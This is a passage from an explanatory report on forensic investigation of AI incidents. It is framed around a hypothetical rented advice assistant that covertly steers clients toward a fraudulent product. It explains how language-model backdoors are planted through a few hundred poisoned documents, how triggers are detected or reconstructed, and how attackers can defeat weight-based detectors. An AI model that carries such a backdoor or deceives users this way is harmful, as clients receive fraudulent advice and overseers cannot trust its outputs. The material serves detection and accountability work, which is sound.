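Suppliers can remove much of this variation if they accept slower service. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that the company then got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the method. In 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while its repeatable mode gave one. The average slowdown was 34%. The repeatable mode also works above temperature zero if the operator records the seed.

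A supplier may not want to slow every customer down because a few need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single request that had to be repeatable cut the output of a whole batch by 56%. It proposes answering at full speed, then checking the requests that must be repeatable and redoing them where the result differs. Qi and colleagues instead keep the layout of the request that must be repeatable constant while the others in the batch change. One version of their method added less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching, but the guarantee of repeatability holds only for one fixed batch size and configuration.

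Changing hardware is a separate problem. Cooper and colleagues made the largest group of calculations in a model bit-for-bit identical across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Their method doesn't cover every part of the model, so it can't guarantee that whole answers will match.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that suppliers can keep their normal software and still let others repeat a calculation exactly if they record five things: the GPU model, the exact weights, how they divided the work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. A replay above temperature zero also needs the sampling settings and the seed. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on ordinary processors, and in tests on parts of a small model it matched every intermediate value. An investigator might therefore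 be able to repeat a calculation without the same hardware.

Cankaya found only one source of true randomness, a type of operation in which parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish, and found it only in certain compressed models. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the list may not always be enough. On one type of NVIDIA GPU, a standard component gave different outputs on repeated runs even with a single request in the batch, and the variation stopped when they switched the component off. A supplier should check that its own system gives the same output when rerun before anyone relies on a replay as evidence.

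Investigators can also check the recorded answer instead of generating a new one. Karvonen and colleagues give the recorded answer to a trusted copy of the model and check, token by token, whether the copy would have chosen the same token with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match when the supplier has run the model honestly. One mismatch doesn't affect the tokens after it, because the copy always continues from the recorded text. The method suits a supplier that has kept the seed and the weights, but the advice firm has neither.

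### How many replays are enough

When investigators cannot replay an incident exactly, they can run the system many times and count how often the behaviour appears. If it occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, 100 runs give a 63% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires 299.

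| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the behaviour's rate when it never appears in replay. After *n* replays without the behaviour, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/*n*. If the advice firm tried the suspect document 20 times and never saw the steering, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the approximation gives 15%). After 300 clean replays the limit is 1%, which could still mean about 20 cases of bad advice across 2,000 client conversations.

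These figures assume that the runs are independent, that the rate stays the same throughout, and that the investigator recognises the behaviour each time. The runs are not independent if they all use the same seed, if a repeatable server runs at temperature zero, or if the supplier returns a stored answer to a repeated question. In each case, 299 replays provide no more information than one. The rate changes if there is an update partway through the series or if the server sends some requests to a different model. The investigator should therefore record the time and the returned model name for every run, and spread the runs over different times of day to cover different server loads.

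The 3/*n* limit applies only to the system that the investigator rebuilt. If that system lacks a document or a backdoor's trigger phrase that was present in the incident, investigators can't learn anything about the incident from clean runs, however many they do. They should also decide on the number of runs beforehand and report all of them, because someone who keeps going until the behaviour appears can make a rare event look common.

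If the steering appears in 6 of 300 replays, the system can produce it under those conditions, but the document may not be the cause. The firm should also run 300 replays without the document, alternating them with the replays that include it so that a change at the supplier would affect both equally.

### Proving which model answered

All these calculations depend on testing the right model. Model version attestation, which the regulator lacked in the advice firm's case, would prove which model that is. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it as timestamped proof of the model version, configuration, retrieval data and serving conditions behind an answer. They list it as a capability the field still needs, and existing tools each cover only part of it.

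Model signing identifies a set of files and who vouched for them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the models, datasets and software that make up a system, and can help an investigator find out which version a firm was meant to be running. Neither records which files produced a given answer. A supplier could add a signed receipt to each answer, naming the model version, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that such a receipt is only a claim by the supplier, the party under suspicion. The receipt would still have some value in a dispute, because the supplier couldn't change its account later.

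With hardware attestation, a protected area of the chip signs a statement about the software running on it. A customer then has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware instead of the supplier. Song adds that the method works only on particular GPUs, and not on the AI chips that Google and Amazon design.

Song's own proposal uses cryptographic proofs. The supplier publishes a commitment to its model, a code that fixes the weights and hidden instructions without revealing them. With each answer, it produces a proof that the committed model generated that text. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, which took about 10 milliseconds in one test, but producing a proof for a very small model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

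Under the default settings, a supplier could also skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Stricter thresholds are possible but take more resources. The proofs don't show whether outside tools returned true information, so a false web page would pass unnoticed. The scheme comes from a single-author preprint by Song, so it needs outside testing before a court could rely on it.

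Until something better exists, an investigator can combine weaker evidence: a signed model, a deployment log that shows when the supplier installed it, and a receipt for each answer. All three come from the supplier, but to deceive the investigator, the supplier would have to falsify them consistently.

### What to log beforehand, and the conflict with privacy

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025) advises organisations to record prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to an agent's memory before any incident occurs. To replay a response, the firm also needs the finished context window, the version of the retrieval store and the text of any web page the agent read. The supplier needs to record the model version, the sampling settings, the seed and Cankaya's five items. Most of these stay the same between requests, so the extra storage is small. The batch size adds one number per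 step, although some servers also need to record the length of each request in the batch.

Keeping conversations as evidence creates a privacy risk. Clients of an advice firm discuss their debts, health and families, and a thief could steal those records or an employee could misuse them. Privacy practice therefore favours collecting little and deleting it soon. But early deletion can remove the first bad answers before anyone can replay them, as the suppliers' 30-day limits might in the advice firm's case. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that investigators' access has to be balanced against privacy and confidentiality, but they don't say how. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. This sets a minimum for some firms but doesn't settle how much of each conversation they should keep.

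Part of the conflict goes away if the firm keeps the encrypted conversation and the supplier stores only its hash. If the two later disagree, the firm produces the text, and checking it against the supplier's hash shows whether anyone has altered it. Someone could work out a short message by hashing likely sentences until one matched. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing prevents this.

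Cankaya proposes something similar for the calculation itself. Storing all of a model's intermediate results would be infeasible, but the supplier can keep a hash of one late result that depends on nearly everything calculated before it. An investigator who repeats the calculation can check the same result against that hash. Cankaya also found that the number of requests in the batch affected the answer under test, but what other customers wrote never did. If that holds generally, a supplier can support exact replay for one customer without keeping other customers' conversations.

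Song's proofs go further by hiding the supplier's instructions and the model's reasoning from whoever checks the proof. But neither a proof nor a hash can recover a deleted conversation, so at least one party has to keep the text for as long as it might take to discover an incident.

That party should probably be the firm, which already holds the clients' data and is accountable to them for it. It could keep full records longer when the assistant moves money or recommends a product, and delete small talk early. It could encrypt the records, require two people to approve access, and log each time someone opens them. Once anyone suspects an incident, the firm should suspend automatic deletion for the affected period and ask the supplier to do the same. These measures reduce the risk to clients but don't remove it. A firm that chooses shorter retention should know how far back it will be able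 to investigate.

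## Examining a model for tampering

If investigators can't explain an incident from the logs and documents, they may have to examine the model. They obtain the copy that was in use, identify it, compare it with a trusted copy and search it for a backdoor. Most of these methods require the weights, so in the advice firm's case the supplier would have to do the work or give an outside examiner access.

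### Recovering a model from memory

The copy of a model stored on disk isn't always the right one to examine. It may be encrypted or on a server in another country, and some models keep learning after deployment, so the stored copy falls out of date. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called AiP that rebuilds a model from the contents of a computer's memory.

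The investigator copies the main memory and, immediately afterwards, the GPU's memory. The GPU holds the weights as long runs of numbers, but the information about where each layer of the model begins and ends is in main memory. AiP finds the Python program that was running the model and searches the objects that Python tracks for the one with the structure of a neural network. It reads the name, shape and size of each layer from that object. It then searches memory for data that fits each description, discards data no longer in use, and follows the remaining references into the GPU's memory to collect the weights. Finally, it creates an empty model of the same design on the investigator's computer and fills in the weights.

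Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on 30 models that classified traffic signs, small photographs or film reviews. They ran five designs on each of six versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks (software libraries for building and running models). AiP recovered every layer and weight, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took 1 to 11 minutes for PyTorch models and 17 minutes to six hours for TensorFlow models.

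In another test, the researchers copied the memory every five minutes while training two models and fed them poisoned data partway through. Between one copy and the next, the planted trigger went from almost never working to working about 98% of the time in one model and every time in the other, while the models' ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A series of memory copies could therefore date an attack to within minutes, although few organisations are likely to have such a series.

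A white-box test on the recovered models found the planted backdoor in every poisoned model, in about an hour and a half each. It also raised four false alarms, two for the stop-sign category and two for the background category, all in models that did have a backdoor. A black-box test took around two days per model and found none of the backdoors. The comparison is a strong argument for obtaining the weights, though it covers only one pair of tests and only image models.

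AiP needs a complete copy of the memory, and some chips have protected regions designed to prevent such copying. Someone also has to adapt AiP to each new framework. The largest model in the test had 94.6 million weights. Large language models have billions, often spread over several GPUs, and no published tool appears to recover one in this way. *Exploring Runtime Evolution in Android* (2025), a study of memory forensics on phones, still cites AiP as the framework for recovering and rerunning models. Murtuza captured the memory of computers running local language models to find prompts and settings, not to rebuild the models.

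This gap matters little for the advice firm. A rented language model usually stays the same between updates, so the supplier's stored weights should match the ones that were running, provided its deployment records are reliable.

### What a model file contains

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can hide malicious code in a model file so that loading the file runs the code. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they won't find a backdoor that the model learned in training, because it consists only of weights.

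Baggili and Behzadan's model "ballistics" aims to trace a model to its maker, as examiners trace a bullet to a gun. In *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (2022), Edwards, McCullough and colleagues worked out what an investigator could learn from a model's file. The framework's name often appears in plain text in the first few lines, but the file extension alone does not reliably identify the framework. The file may also contain the names of software libraries, the model's layers and its parameters. The model's author is much harder to identify, because existing methods for attributing software depend on a programmer's style, and the file contains none of the programmer's code.

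Edwards and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that recommends for or against surgery and suddenly begins to give bad advice, after which several patients die. Someone may have replaced the model, poisoned it gradually, or built it to be malicious from the start. The cause could also be innocent, such as an updated software library, a fault in the code that prepares patient data, or newly added data fields that made the model less accurate. They suggest checking the system logs for a command that downloaded another model. Finding one could settle whether the model was replaced, without any analysis of the weights.

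The hospital case is invented, and the paper reports no error rates, so model ballistics is still more of a proposal than a method that could pass the Daubert test.

### Whether one model derives from another

An investigator may need to know whether a suspect model is a modified copy of another, for example because the other model was stolen or has a known backdoor. Comparing hashes can't establish this, since any change to the weights changes the hash. A model fingerprint is a pattern of answers characteristic of one model that, ideally, survives further training. Edwards and colleagues describe taking a fingerprint as interrogating the model, in which the investigator enters various inputs and analyses the outputs.

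To test whether a suspect model descends from a supposed parent, the investigator should put the same questions to both and to several unrelated models. Models trained on similar public text give many of the same answers anyway, so agreement between the suspect and the parent is evidence of descent only if it clearly exceeds the agreement between the parent and the unrelated models.

Owners can make the test easier by watermarking the model, which means training it to give prearranged labels to a few special inputs. Suppose the owner picks ten such inputs and assigns each a label at random from ten possibilities. If an unrelated model did no better than guessing, it would match all ten labels about once in ten billion tries. But it would match three or more about 7% of the time, so a partial match, which a stolen copy might give after retraining, needs more caution.

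Edwards and colleagues warn that people can tamper with or forge watermarks. An owner might also notice odd answers in a rival's model and claim afterwards that they were a watermark. Depositing the special inputs with a third party before any dispute would prevent this.

Besides watermarks and fingerprints, Staeves and colleagues list the base model and the training checkpoints as evidence. A developer who can produce a series of checkpoints leading to the disputed model has good evidence of having trained it, and investigators can compare the earliest checkpoint with the supposed parent model.

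### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

Investigators who have both the suspect model and a trusted copy of the model it started from can subtract one set of weights from the other. If *W* is a block of weights in the suspect model and *W*₀ is the same block in the trusted copy, the difference Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀ is everything that fine-tuning changed in that block. Most of the difference normally comes from legitimate training, and investigators have to find the part that doesn't.

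Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the model's vocabulary. A model that has learned to watch for a trigger should have changed unusually in its response to the trigger's tokens. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the training data. Rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes a handful of clean models from the same base and converts each token's score into a standard score:

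*z* = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

The token with the highest *z* becomes the candidate. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

The method identified one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models. It also flagged two of six clean models at first, but none after Khilar corrected for differences in how much training had changed each model's weights. Six models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. By the same calculation that gives the limit for clean replays, a true rate as high as 39% would be consistent with no false alarms in six.

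A difference in the weights also doesn't identify the cause of the behaviour. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its trusted value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method had found differences that accompany the backdoor, but the backdoor could work without them.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found another way to misread a difference. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight comparisons ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, because it had detected a phrase the model learned to recognise. Such phrases are common after any fine-tuning and are harmless unless they also change what the model does. An investigator therefore has to test each candidate phrase on the running model.

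They also compared methods that look for differences in the models' weights, in their internal activity on ordinary text, and in their next-word probabilities. The strongest single method, based on weights, put a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real investigator would have to recognise it in a list. The weight comparisons missed some deliberately disguised backdoors, and the activity and output comparisons missed others. No single method caught both kinds, so an investigator should use more than one. Khilar likewise found that an attacker who knows the weight-based method can defeat it without making the backdoor less effective.

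Weight analysis also "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", according to a TrojAI conclusion that Khilar quotes. TrojAI is a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models. Khilar cites one type of weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

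All of this assumes that the reference copy is clean. If the supplier's base model already had the backdoor, both copies would contain it and subtracting one from the other would not reveal it.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Investigators without a trusted copy of the model can search for an input that makes it misbehave. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes two families of detection methods, this kind of search and weight analysis. The search works fairly well for image classifiers. For each category, a program looks for the smallest change that makes the model put other images into that category. If one category needs a far smaller change than the rest, a backdoor probably targets that category, and that change resembles the trigger. The white-box test on the models that AiP recovered worked this way.

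Triggers are harder to find in text because a program can't adjust a word by a tiny amount and see whether it is getting closer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Ordinary words also cause false leads. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which legitimately pushes a review-rating model toward "positive". Khilar reports that in one public competition, methods of this kind recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly what random sentences would have achieved.

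Newer scanners avoid the blind search. One of them, BAIT, looks for the response that the attacker wanted, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and lets the model continue after many different prompts. The continuations normally vary with the prompt, so a sentence that follows every time is probably planted. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models and got an average AUC of 0.98, against about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT assumes that the planted response has a fixed wording, so it might miss an assistant that recommends a fraudulent product in different words each time.

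Microsoft's scanner searches for the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on and can be made to repeat them. They also found that a trigger produces unusual patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier words. The scanner extracts memorised text, then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these patterns (The Hacker News, 2026). It needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model whose owner keeps them private.

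The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, according to Khilar, and AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the tested models had 270 million to 14 billion weights and that the method focuses on fixed triggers.

That last limit may be serious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter instead of a set phrase. The researchers sampled 512 pieces of text from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. A scanner that starts from leaked text would have had little relevant text to use, though the researchers tested only the premise that models leak their triggers, and with a single sampling setting.

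| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | Highest false-alarm rate consistent with the test (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Khilar's weight comparison, after correction | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| BAIT | AUC of 0.98 on 153 models | Depends on the chosen threshold | – |

Developers also find it hard to build a scanner that recognizes clean models as clean. In its first trial, on three backdoored and five clean models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because they contained some anomaly it couldn't explain. An earlier version had flagged a harmless tutorial on text encoding.

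A scanner may find a working trigger that isn't the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the intended trigger also set off the harmful responses in backdoored models. A reconstructed phrase can prove that the hidden behaviour exists, but an investigator who searches the logs for that exact phrase could miss the real attack.

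### Tests on internal activations

Other tests examine a model's activations while it processes a prompt. A probe is a small program trained to distinguish two kinds of activation, such as those that precede normal behaviour and those that precede harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that achieved an AUC above 0.99 on models with planted backdoors, even though their training examples did not include the trigger. It cautions that this result may not hold for other model families or against an attacker who prepared for a known probe.

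These tests are most useful to an investigator who has kept the prompts from the incident. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a monitor called Watch the Weights, which compares the activations from each prompt with the main changes that fine-tuning made. Khilar reports that it caught 56–100% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless ones. If the advice firm handed over 2,000 logged conversations with one prompt each, the supplier would have up to about 20 false leads to read, which is manageable.

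Recognising a triggered prompt doesn't explain how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with planted triggers that made them continue English text in French or German. It broke the models' activations down into simpler components called features, which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some of the features that detected the trigger didn't control the language of the answer. To show that a feature matters, an investigator has to switch it off and check whether the behaviour stops. The paper showed this for some features in the stream of information that passes between layers.

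The advice firm can't run any of these tests on a model it rents. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* describes a method the firm could use instead, called Chain-of-Scrutiny. The user prompts the model to reason through its answer and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a backdoor. Language models also contradict themselves without any tampering, so such a conflict would justify little more than a request to the supplier.

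### What a positive result means

Suppose a scanner flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor then depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan.

If a company scans 100,000 models from a public website and one in 1,000 has a backdoor, 100 of the models are backdoored. A scanner that catches 90 of these and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models raises 5,085 alarms, of which only 90 (1.8%) are real.

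Now suppose that the supplier in the advice firm's case has already found an unexplained login to the server that holds its fine-tuning data, and investigators put the chance of a backdoor at 30%. Among 1,000 such cases, 300 models would have a backdoor and the scanner would flag 270 of them, along with 35 of the 700 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is 270 out of 305, or 89%.

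| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 4.3% |

The calculation depends on accurate error rates. For Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, an investigator who cautiously assumed a false-alarm rate of 21% would get 65% instead of 89% in the supplier's case. The rates also come from backdoors that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than those of a capable attacker, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of a clean model than the last column suggests. Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs certain kinds of network directly can plant a backdoor that no practical test could detect. The proofs don't cover attackers who can only poison training data, but they mean that a scan can't certify a model as clean.

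The 30% must come from evidence other than the scan. If investigators raised their estimate because a scan flagged the model, then used the same result in the calculation, they would count it twice. A second scanner adds less evidence than it seems to if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, two tools that compare the model with the same base could both flag a harmless phrase from the model's training data, as happened with Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls.

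An expert witness should therefore state the scanner's error rates separately from the prior evidence, because a court may accept the error rates but disagree that the login made a backdoor 30% likely.

### Whether someone built the system to do harm

Confirming a backdoor does not establish who put it there or why. In *Towards AI forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2023) ask whether someone built a system to cause the incident. They call a system "malicious by design" if someone trained, designed or changed it to behave maliciously. They expect the answer to be expressed as a likelihood, for example by comparing how probable the observed decisions are for this model and for others.

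They tried this on a simulated drone that films football matches. The normal version follows the referee, while the malicious version also recognises one player by her shirt number so that it can fall on her. They recorded which images most strongly activated each part of the drone's image classifier, and had a person check whether those images showed the targeted number. In the top layers of the malicious classifiers, an average of 5% of these images showed the number, compared with none in the harmless ones.

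The contrast shrank when the harmless drone also had to tell players apart, which required reading shirt numbers. The top-layer averages were then 1.3% for the malicious versions and 0.4% for the harmless ones. An investigator who looked only at the suspect model could have mistaken a normal skill for evidence of tampering. Schneider and Breitinger conclude that the test requires a harmless model for comparison, which investigators may have to train themselves, and a person to judge which similarities matter.

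Their second case shows why ordinary testing can miss a malicious design. A parcel drone is meant to drop its load on a marked landing area, but an attacker wants it to drop parcels on a particular person. They modelled this with classifiers trained on a standard set of photographs. When the attacker replaced the normal training examples for the drop with malicious ones, the classifier failed on 99% of normal cases, which anyone would notice. When the attacker kept the normal examples and added the malicious ones, it failed on 42%, about the same as an untouched classifier, which was itself rather inaccurate and failed on 40%. Investigators could find the added behaviour only by testing images related to the incident and examining the activations.

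Schneider and Breitinger used small image classifiers in both experiments and knew what the attacker wanted. In a real case, the same behaviour can have several origins. If a phrase makes the advice firm's assistant recommend the fraudulent product, an outsider or an employee of the supplier may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, or the supplier may have bought contaminated data without checking it.

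Some hidden responses are also legitimate, such as watermarks and the abnormal examples that some developers train a model to memorise. A scanner that looks for memorised oddities could mistake either for a backdoor, so investigators should ask the developer for a list of the watermarks and examples it added, preferably one written before the incident.

Evidence of intent is more likely to come from the people and data around the model. Schneider and Breitinger note that training data alone may be enough to show malice. Their example is a self-driving car whose training set includes a picture of a person on a crossing with the label "accelerate". One such picture could be a tired worker's mistake, but hundreds added from the same account and showing the same person would be hard to explain as an accident.

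## Tracing harmful behaviour to the data behind it

If the supplier confirms that the advice firm's assistant has a backdoor, the supplier still has to find the examples that taught the model to recommend the fraudulent product. Without them, it can't be sure of removing the backdoor and has little chance of learning who planted it. The examples are hard to find because an attacker needs very few of them.

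### How few documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it.

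The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the poisoning was no less effective on them. In the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model of that size, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

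Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But 250 poisoned documents isn't a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, the largest commercial models are bigger than any in the study, and further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor the study tested.

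Investigators can't expect to find a few hundred poisoned documents in a large training set by sampling. If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, they would need a random sample of about 1.2 million to have a 95% chance of including even one. At a minute per document, reading that sample would take one person about ten years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which is easy if it contains gibberish but much harder if it looks like a plausible product review.

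A single poisoned document would prove that someone had tampered with the data, but the supplier needs to find nearly all of them to remove the trigger. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that the trigger can return if investigators miss some of the poison, even if the developer removes everything they found and retrains the model from scratch. If an attacker had planted 500 documents and the supplier removed half, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model.

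### Influence functions

Instead of sampling, investigators can start from the bad answer and ask which training examples made it more likely. In principle, they could remove one example, retrain the model and see whether it still gives the answer. They would have to repeat this for every example, which is impossible for a large model. An influence function estimates the result without any retraining:

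*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the bad answer. The loss, *L*, measures how badly the finished model predicts a piece of text. The gradient, ∇*L*, gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss on the training data curves as the weights change.

The right-hand part of the formula, *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*), estimates how the weights would have differed if the model had been trained without *z*. In directions where the loss curves sharply, removing one example changes the weights little, because a larger change would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. The left-hand part estimates how much the change in weights would alter the loss on the bad answer. (The ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied item by item and the results added up.) A high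 positive score predicts that the model would have been less likely to give the bad answer without *z*.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the two gradients are 2 and 3, and the curvature is 4. The score is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. Investigators divide the score by the number of training examples to get the predicted change in loss. With 1,000 examples, the loss on the bad answer would rise by 0.0015. If the curvature were 0.5, the score would be 12.

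For large language models, this is only an approximation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, when the loss is still flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual corrections make the formula solvable but change what it measures. Retraining also gives somewhat different results each time, so even the exact effect of removing one example varies between runs.

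The Hessian is also far too large to calculate. For a model with a billion weights, it would contain a billion times a billion numbers. One family of methods leaves it out and compares gradients. Others, such as K-FAC, approximate it with much smaller tables for each layer.

Poisoning creates a further problem because it works through groups of examples. If 250 documents teach a model the same backdoor, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so even a perfectly accurate influence score could be close to zero for every one. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried influence functions on a poisoned image classifier. Less than 69% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found less than 69% of the poisoned examples (recall). On a larger image collection, they gave up after the calculation had run for 15 days on four graphics cards.

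### The newest tests on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can identify the training data behind a language model's behaviour. They took a behaviour, such as choosing correctly between "himself" and "herself", removed the sentences that exhibited it from the training data, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the behaviour, the removed sentences were probably responsible. They then checked how many of the removed sentences were among the ten that each method ranked highest.

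The results varied widely by behaviour. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed data. For "himself" and "herself" the best result was 30%, and for facts such as a country's capital it was 35%. When K-FAC traced facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia, 66% of its top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. An investigator who asks why the assistant recommends a fraudulent product might similarly get a list of documents that only name the product.

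To get those percentages, the researchers scored each sentence for the correct answer and for a wrong one, then took the difference, which removes much of what the answers have in common. For some behaviours, the scores for the correct answer alone weren't enough. The supplier could do the same by subtracting the scores for the advice the assistant should have given from the scores for the advice it did give. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, so a large commercial model may give different results.

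Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that two attribution methods did worse when many documents taught the same fact. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one, and varied the number of documents per fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50, it found less than 10%. A method related to K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. This weakness matters for poisoning because an attacker who plants a backdoor usually repeats the same lesson in many documents.

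Yu and colleagues traced the failure to the way the methods score a document. Only a few tokens carry the relevant information, but the methods average over all of them. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a planted phrase so well that it gives the next token a probability of 99%, that token's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without this factor.

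The researchers removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%, and across six methods the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also helped on an existing set of real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its factual accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% under the original scoring.

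These are large improvements, but the tests used single-token answers, and the best number of tokens to count varied between tasks. Investigators can't tune that number in a real case because they don't know the right documents in advance.

A simple word search is a good first step. Both groups compared the influence methods with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 found the "himself" and "herself" sentences perfectly and did well throughout Yu and colleagues' tests. The supplier should search its fine-tuning data for the product's name before it tries anything more elaborate. An attacker can avoid obvious words, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the data is harmless.

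Fine-tuning sets are easier to investigate because they are much smaller. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of which (5%) contained a trigger and an altered response. The usual gradient methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. The paper's method, RepT, traces gradients through the model's internal representations, and it identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. That is encouraging for the advice firm's case, although an attacker needs to poison far less than 5% of a large training set.

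Because attribution methods give different results, a party to a dispute could run several and report only the result that suits it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises this risk and warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view of what influenced a model. A supplier facing a lawsuit should have to disclose every method it tried.

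Retraining gives stronger evidence than any score, and it is often affordable for a fine-tuned model. The supplier can fine-tune the base model again with the suspect examples removed, then with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead, and repeat both several times. If the steering disappears only when the suspect examples are missing, the supplier has evidence that those examples caused it.

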